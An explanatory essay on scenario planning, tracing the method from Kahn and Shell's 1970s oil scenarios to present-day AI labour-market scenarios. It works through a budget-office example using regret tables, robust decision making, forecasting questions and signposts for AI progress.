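Governments and companies have to make some decisions about the 2030s before anyone can forecast that decade reliably, but they can work out what they would do in several different futures. This approach, called scenario analysis, began in the 1950s, when government agencies in the United States and France used it for decisions with effects that would last decades. Herman Kahn, one of its pioneers, studied nuclear war at RAND. Planners had no past war between nuclear powers to learn from. Kahn thought that imagining one in detail could give them "ersatz experience", a phrase quoted in Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020).

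The oil company Royal Dutch Shell made the method famous. In *Scenarios*, Pierre Wack (1985) describes how he and his colleagues developed it there from about 1970.

### How Shell prepared for an oil crisis

Wack's first attempt at scenarios, at Shell's French subsidiary, combined two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market. The four scenarios didn't help managers make decisions, because managers already knew that both things were uncertain. Wack calls these "first-generation" scenarios. A pair of scenarios with oil at $20 and $40 a barrel has the same weakness.

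His team then tried to separate what was uncertain from what was already settled. They looked for "predetermined elements", like the water that predictably reaches cities downstream a few days after heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. To find them in the oil market, the planners studied what each producing country wanted. Consumers were on course to need far more Middle Eastern oil. But a country like Saudi Arabia, with huge reserves and a small population, would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground. The countries that could spend the money didn't have enough oil to meet that demand. The planners concluded that producers would eventually hold back supply and prices would rise steeply.

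Shell's planners presented two groups of scenarios to the company's top managers in September 1972. In one group, a supply crisis arrived in 1975. In the other, the world avoided a crisis, but only through implausible events. For example, the "three miracles" scenario required large oil discoveries in every region at once, producers willing to sell as much as customers wanted, and no war or accident that interrupted supply. Managers could see how much would have to go right for their existing plans to work.

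The crisis came in October 1973. Shell's planners had the timing wrong by about two years, but they had considered the right kind of change. Even so, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's most important decision centres had really acted on the 1972 scenarios.

Planners now usually follow steps like these, shown here for a government that wants to prepare for job losses from AI:

1. Choose the decision and the date, such as how much to spend by 2030 on helping people who lose their jobs.
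2. List what is largely settled. Nearly everyone who will be working in 2030 has already been born, and companies have already begun to build many of the data centres that will be running by then.
3. Choose the uncertainties that matter most for the decision, such as how much office work AI can do alone and how quickly firms hand it over.
4. Combine them into three or four distinct futures, and work out how each would come about and how people would respond.
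5. Test the current plan in each future.
6. Choose signposts, which are observable indicators that show which scenario is unfolding.

Scenario analysis can guard against missing a whole kind of event because it doesn't depend on a single model. A growth model without banks can't produce a banking crisis, but someone writing a scenario can add one and then ask what the government would do. The method still protects only against futures that the participants think of.

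### Whether scenarios improve judgement

Shell's experience is limited evidence for scenario planning, because it covers one company and was described by a man who had run its scenario team, but there is little stronger evidence. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, mention a study in which companies that used scenario planning grew faster and made more profit. However, successful companies may have more time and money for planning.

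Most experiments on scenarios have tested whether they make people less overconfident. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning*, people tend to start from the present and adjust too little, which makes their ranges for the future too narrow. In 1993 the management scholar Paul Schoemaker found that his business students widened these ranges when they used scenarios, but his study had no control group. In a 1996 study that did have a control group, Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found that psychology students became more confident in fifty-year forecasts of things like Chicago's murder rate after using scenarios.

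Phadnis and colleagues worked with experts on real decisions. American transport agencies invited shippers, hauliers and officials to judge possible investments for the next 30 years, such as roads, railways and ports. Each expert gave an opinion on every project, spent half a day on one scenario, then heard how the projects had fared in the others. In the first workshop, the share of judgements in favour of a project fell from 80 to 73 percent. In the second, 69 percent of judgements changed in some way, but average confidence rose only from 81.1 to 81.4 percent. The experts also came to prefer investments that would be easier to adapt later. This study also had no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had a similar effect.

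In another experiment, reported in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019), scenarios did harm. The researchers asked 68 business students to forecast next week's demand for six phones and tablets from 20 weeks of figures. They had generated the figures by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so they knew the best possible forecast. Some students also read an optimistic and a pessimistic story about each product.

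| | Average error of the forecasts |
|---|---|
| Forecasting software | 10.7 units |
| Students without scenarios | 16.9 units |
| Students with mild scenarios | 24.3 units |
| Students with strong scenarios | 23.4 units |

The students seem to have believed whichever story matched the latest figure. If demand had just risen by chance, the optimistic story gave them a reason to expect it to stay high. Scenarios didn't eliminate overconfidence either. All three groups' answers implied a standard deviation of 5 or 6 units, but the true value was 12.5 for half the products and 25 for the rest.

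Forecasting next week's phone sales from a stable series is very different from planning for transformative AI, and the stories contained no real information about demand. The transport workshops are a closer match. They suggest that scenarios change which projects experts support and make them value flexibility, but we don't know whether those experts made better decisions. It seems sensible to use scenarios for choosing between plans, but not for short-range forecasts that good data already supports.

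### Convincing stories and missing futures

Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less likely to come true, because each added step also has to happen. People who judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer version of it commit the conjunction fallacy. Schoemaker thinks scenario planning works by using this bias to counter another, because a vivid story makes people take seriously a future they would otherwise have ignored. If so, a planner needs several equally vivid scenarios, since a single one could just replace one overconfident view with another.

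*AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four others, is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports that supporters of such stories say critics of a detailed story have to explain which step they doubt. Sceptics say that a chain of plausible steps can be implausible as a whole. Kokotajlo has since moved his own estimate from about 2027 to about 2030.

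Nobody can score scenarios that lack probabilities, so their writers can also claim success too easily. If a set of four covers a wide range, one of them will nearly always resemble what happened. Practitioners reply that prediction was never really the aim, a point made in Harvard Business Review's history of Shell's planning (2013). That is reasonable, but a government that pays for scenarios every few years still needs a way to tell whether they are any good.

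The most serious problem is that a set of scenarios can leave out what actually happens, either because its authors didn't think of it or because their model can't handle it.

### What AI scenario sets cover

Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030 all describe AI taking over office work and differ in how fast it happens, much as Wack's $20 and $40 oil scenarios differ only in price. This makes it easy to see what each growth figure assumes, but none of the three covers a future in which AI can do most office work and firms hardly use it. Readers can enter that combination themselves in the online version.

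Korinek and colleagues list what their model omits, including financial disruption, catastrophic risks and rapid progress in robotics. These omissions matter for different decisions.

- Financial disruption: In all three scenarios, GDP in 2030 is higher than it would be without AI. If investors stopped funding AI companies and a recession followed, it could be lower. A finance ministry that used only these scenarios would never test its budget against an AI bust.
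- Catastrophe: A large cyberattack or an engineered epidemic could destroy output in a world where AI is otherwise making people richer. Growth scenarios can't help a government decide how much to spend on preventing one.
- Fast robotics: In the extreme scenario, pay in office and professional jobs is 11.5 percent lower than without AI, and pay in all other jobs is 34 percent higher. A government might conclude that it should retrain programmers as electricians. If robots then improved quickly, it would have paid to move people into the next occupations to be automated.

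The model also leaves out how governments respond. According to Anthropic, some economists who reviewed a draft doubted that jobs exposed to AI would shrink at all, which would make even the direction of the change in employment uncertain.

Anthropic surveyed 10,980 American adults about what they expected from AI and ran their answers through the model. The typical answers gave a 2030 GDP 10 percent higher than it would be without AI, which is close to the substantial scenario. About 10 percent of people gave answers that matched the extreme scenario. This figure is the share of people who hold that view, not the probability that the scenario will happen.

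In 2023, Britain's Government Office for Science produced five scenarios for 2030 that cover more kinds of future than Anthropic's do. They differ in how capable AI is, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. In one, fairly narrow AI systems disrupt the job market and the public turns against them. In another, AI disappoints and investors look elsewhere. The scenarios are described mostly in words, so a budget office would have to estimate the costs itself. The OECD's 2026 set is simpler, with four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates by 2030.

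Sarma and colleagues don't offer a set of their own. They rate forecasts of GDP and jobs among the least robust signals of where AI is heading, well below trends in computing power and investment. They recommend using forecasts to decide which futures deserve a plan. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and the review argues that governments should treat rapid AI progress in the same way. Its own coverage has a gap too: it largely assumes that AI investment and progress continue, and it doesn't develop a scenario in which they stall. (Language models wrote most of the review's text, under the direction of researchers who checked it.)

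### A budget office with three policies

Deep uncertainty means that people can't agree on the model, the probabilities or the possible outcomes. In the case of AI, they disagree about all three.

An invented example shows how a government could still choose. A budget office is deciding how to prepare for job losses from AI up to 2030. It expects that without any preparation, lost income and other harm would come to nothing in a modest scenario, $60 billion in a substantial one and $300 billion in an extreme one. It has three options:

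- Wait, which costs nothing now and prevents none of the harm.
- Build a standby system for $20 billion, which can quickly pay benefits and fund retraining and prevents half the harm.
- Start a full programme for $90 billion, which prevents 90 percent of the harm.

In the substantial scenario, for example, the standby system costs 20 + 0.5 × 60 = $50 billion. The office guesses that the modest scenario has a 60 percent chance, the substantial one 35 percent and the extreme one 5 percent, so the expected cost of waiting is 0.60 × 0 + 0.35 × 60 + 0.05 × 300 = $36 billion.

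The office can also calculate regret, the difference between what a policy costs in a scenario and what the best policy for that scenario would have cost. The table shows regret in brackets. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Policy | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Expected cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 60 (10) | 300 (180) | 36 | 180 |
| Standby system | 20 (20) | 50 (0) | 170 (50) | 38 | 50 |
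| Full programme | 90 (90) | 96 (46) | 120 (0) | 94 | 90 |

If the office wants the lowest expected cost, it should wait. If it uses minimax regret, which means choosing the policy whose maximum regret is smallest, it should build the standby system. If it cares only about the worst case, it should start the full programme, which never costs more than $120 billion.

Shell's planners made a similar calculation in 1973. By then they thought an oil crisis was certain, but managers still wanted to build refineries and tankers. So the planners added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the crisis came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much the company would regret preparing too early.

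Minimax regret doesn't require probabilities, which is useful when people can't agree on them, but it gives an unlikely scenario as much weight as a likely one. If the office drops the extreme scenario, the largest regret is 10 for waiting and 20 for the standby system, so waiting is the choice under this rule. People who can't agree on the chance of an extreme future will therefore tend to argue about whether to include it in the list of scenarios.

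It is often more useful to ask how high a probability would have to be to change the decision. The expected cost of waiting equals the expected harm. The standby system costs $20 billion plus half the expected harm, so it is cheaper than waiting once expected harm exceeds $40 billion. The full programme is cheapest above $175 billion. If the other two scenarios keep their relative odds, the standby system has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of the extreme scenario is between about 6 and 55 percent. Two officials who put that chance at 10 and 50 percent could therefore support the same policy.

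### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

Three scenarios are too few to find all of a plan's weaknesses. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND developed a method called robust decision making and described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). It starts from a plan instead of a forecast. A computer tests the plan in hundreds or thousands of futures with different combinations of assumptions, and analysts look for what the failures have in common. They change the plan to deal with those failures and test it again. *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) extends the approach to security policy.

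The budget office could use it to test the standby system. So far it has assumed that the system prevents half the harm, but the share could be lower if agencies can't process claims fast enough. Suppose the office counts the plan as a failure if it costs over $50 billion more than the best alternative. If the harm without help is H and the system prevents a share e of it, the plan costs 20 + (1 − e)H. The full programme costs 90 + 0.1H. The plan then fails when

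(0.9 − e) × H > 120

| Share of harm the standby system prevents | The plan fails if harm without help exceeds |
|---|---|
| 30% | $200 billion |
| 50% | $300 billion |
| 70% | $600 billion |

The plan fails when job losses are large and the standby system works poorly. It does not fail when job losses are small, because the office can waste at most $20 billion. The original table did not show the risk of a poorly working system, because the system prevented half the harm in every scenario. To reduce this risk, the office could test how quickly agencies can pay people, and prepare a law that would let it expand the standby system into the full programme.

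The calculation still depends on the office's judgement about what counts as failure and which assumptions to vary. It also leaves out any future the model can't produce. If a crash in AI shares made it hard for the government to borrow, the office might be unable to pay for the expansion. Thousands of runs wouldn't show this unless someone had included government borrowing in the model.

### Attaching questions to scenarios

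In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed a way to make scenarios testable. Planners write the scenarios, then attach to each a cluster of short-range questions that forecasters can answer with probabilities. Scoblic and Tetlock argue that scenarios are too broad to guide decisions and single forecasts are too narrow. In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (2021), Tetlock and Scoblic say the two groups are split because scenario planners, unlike forecasters, think there are too many possible futures to assign probabilities to them.

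*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, turns this into a procedure for RAND and Metaculus. Planners identify the forces behind each scenario and the early signs of those forces, then write questions about those signs that will have a clear answer by a set date. When an answer surprises them, they revise the scenarios.

Planners could write hundreds of such questions, so Agachi and her co-authors keep those with the most valuable answers. The budget office can calculate that value. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, nearly one in five knowledge workers (people in management, professional, sales and office jobs) is unemployed by 2030. So the office asks whether unemployment among knowledge workers will be higher than among everyone else by the end of 2028. It thinks the chance of this is 2 percent in the modest scenario, 10 percent in the substantial one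 and 50 percent in the extreme one. If it happens, the probability of the extreme scenario rises from 5 percent to

(0.05 × 0.50) / (0.60 × 0.02 + 0.35 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.50) = 35 percent

If the answer is yes, expected harm rises from $36 billion to $133 billion, and the standby system becomes $47 billion cheaper than waiting. If the answer is no, expected harm falls to $28 billion and the office should keep waiting. The chance of a yes is 7.2 percent, so learning the answer is worth about 0.072 × $47 billion, or $3.4 billion. A question whose answer couldn't change the policy would be worth nothing to the office.

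That value holds only if the office can still build the system in time, which is doubtful if it waits until the end of 2028. A less conclusive answer in 2027 could be worth more. The procedure is also new and was presented as exploratory. Question clusters can show which scenario the world is moving towards, but nobody has yet shown that they improve long-range decisions.

### Signposts for AI

Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for rethinking slow timelines: AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, and AI that does more than half of AI research. The table adds other triggers, including signs of two futures that Anthropic's scenarios leave out.

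| What to watch | Data source | Threshold | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's work done with AI | Census Bureau survey of firms, combined with AI companies' usage data | 2.3% or 3.6% by mid-2027 | The substantial scenario above 2.3%, the extreme one above 3.6% |
| Length of programming tasks that AI completes half the time | METR's tests | 80 hours | AI can take on projects of several weeks |
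| Share of AI research that AI does | AI companies' reports and METR's assessments | 50% | Capability may improve much faster |
| Unemployment among knowledge workers | Bureau of Labor Statistics household survey | Above other workers' rate for three months | Office jobs are disappearing faster than people can move |
| Labour productivity growth | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Average above 4.1% over two years | A large gain across the economy |
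| Capital spending planned for 2027 by the five big cloud companies | Company results and analysts' forecasts | Below $794 billion, the forecast for 2026 | An AI bust |
| Share of job tasks that robots do more cheaply than people | Repeats of Anthropic's robot study | 1% before 2030 | Fast robotics |

The thresholds for AI's share of work lie roughly halfway between the paths in Anthropic's three scenarios. Anyone measuring that share still has to guess how much people use AI for the work it affects, and an error of a fifth could make the modest path look like the substantial one. A regular official survey of how many hours people work with AI would cheaply remove much of this guesswork.

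If the task length that METR measures keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will reach 80 hours between spring 2027 and summer 2028. The productivity threshold is 4.1 percent, which is average growth since 1988 (2.0 percent) plus two standard errors for a two-year average (2 × 1.5/√2). Modest gains would not reach it. Anthropic's 40-year projection for robots passes 1 percent in about 2040 if the share grows at a constant rate, so reaching 1 percent before 2030 would be a clear break from the trend.

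The unemployment signpost helps distinguish the effects of AI from those of an ordinary recession. A recession usually raises unemployment in most kinds of work, but in Anthropic's extreme scenario, unemployment rises among knowledge workers and falls among everyone else.

Some false alarms are unavoidable. Suppose each of the first five signposts has a 10 percent chance of crossing its threshold in a given year for reasons unrelated to a faster scenario. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent a year, but the chance of two or more is only 8 percent. The true chance of two or more is probably higher, because several measurements come from the same companies and could be wrong for the same reason.

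Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off a policy automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that their designers expected to last for years, and governments hardly changed their policies. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and the right response depends on what else is happening. But a threshold with no consequence is easy to ignore. A government could commit to publicly reviewing its plan within, say, 60 days of a second signpost crossing its threshold, without fixing the policy response in advance.

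Some signposts also give more warning than others. Unemployment data would show that people need help, but Sarma and colleagues point out that benefit systems and retraining programmes take years of legislation and administrative work to build. In Anthropic's scenarios, nearly all the difference between the three futures appears after 2027. The budget office should therefore use the early signposts, which track what AI can do and how much firms use it, to decide when to build its standby system, and the unemployment figures to decide when to start paying people.
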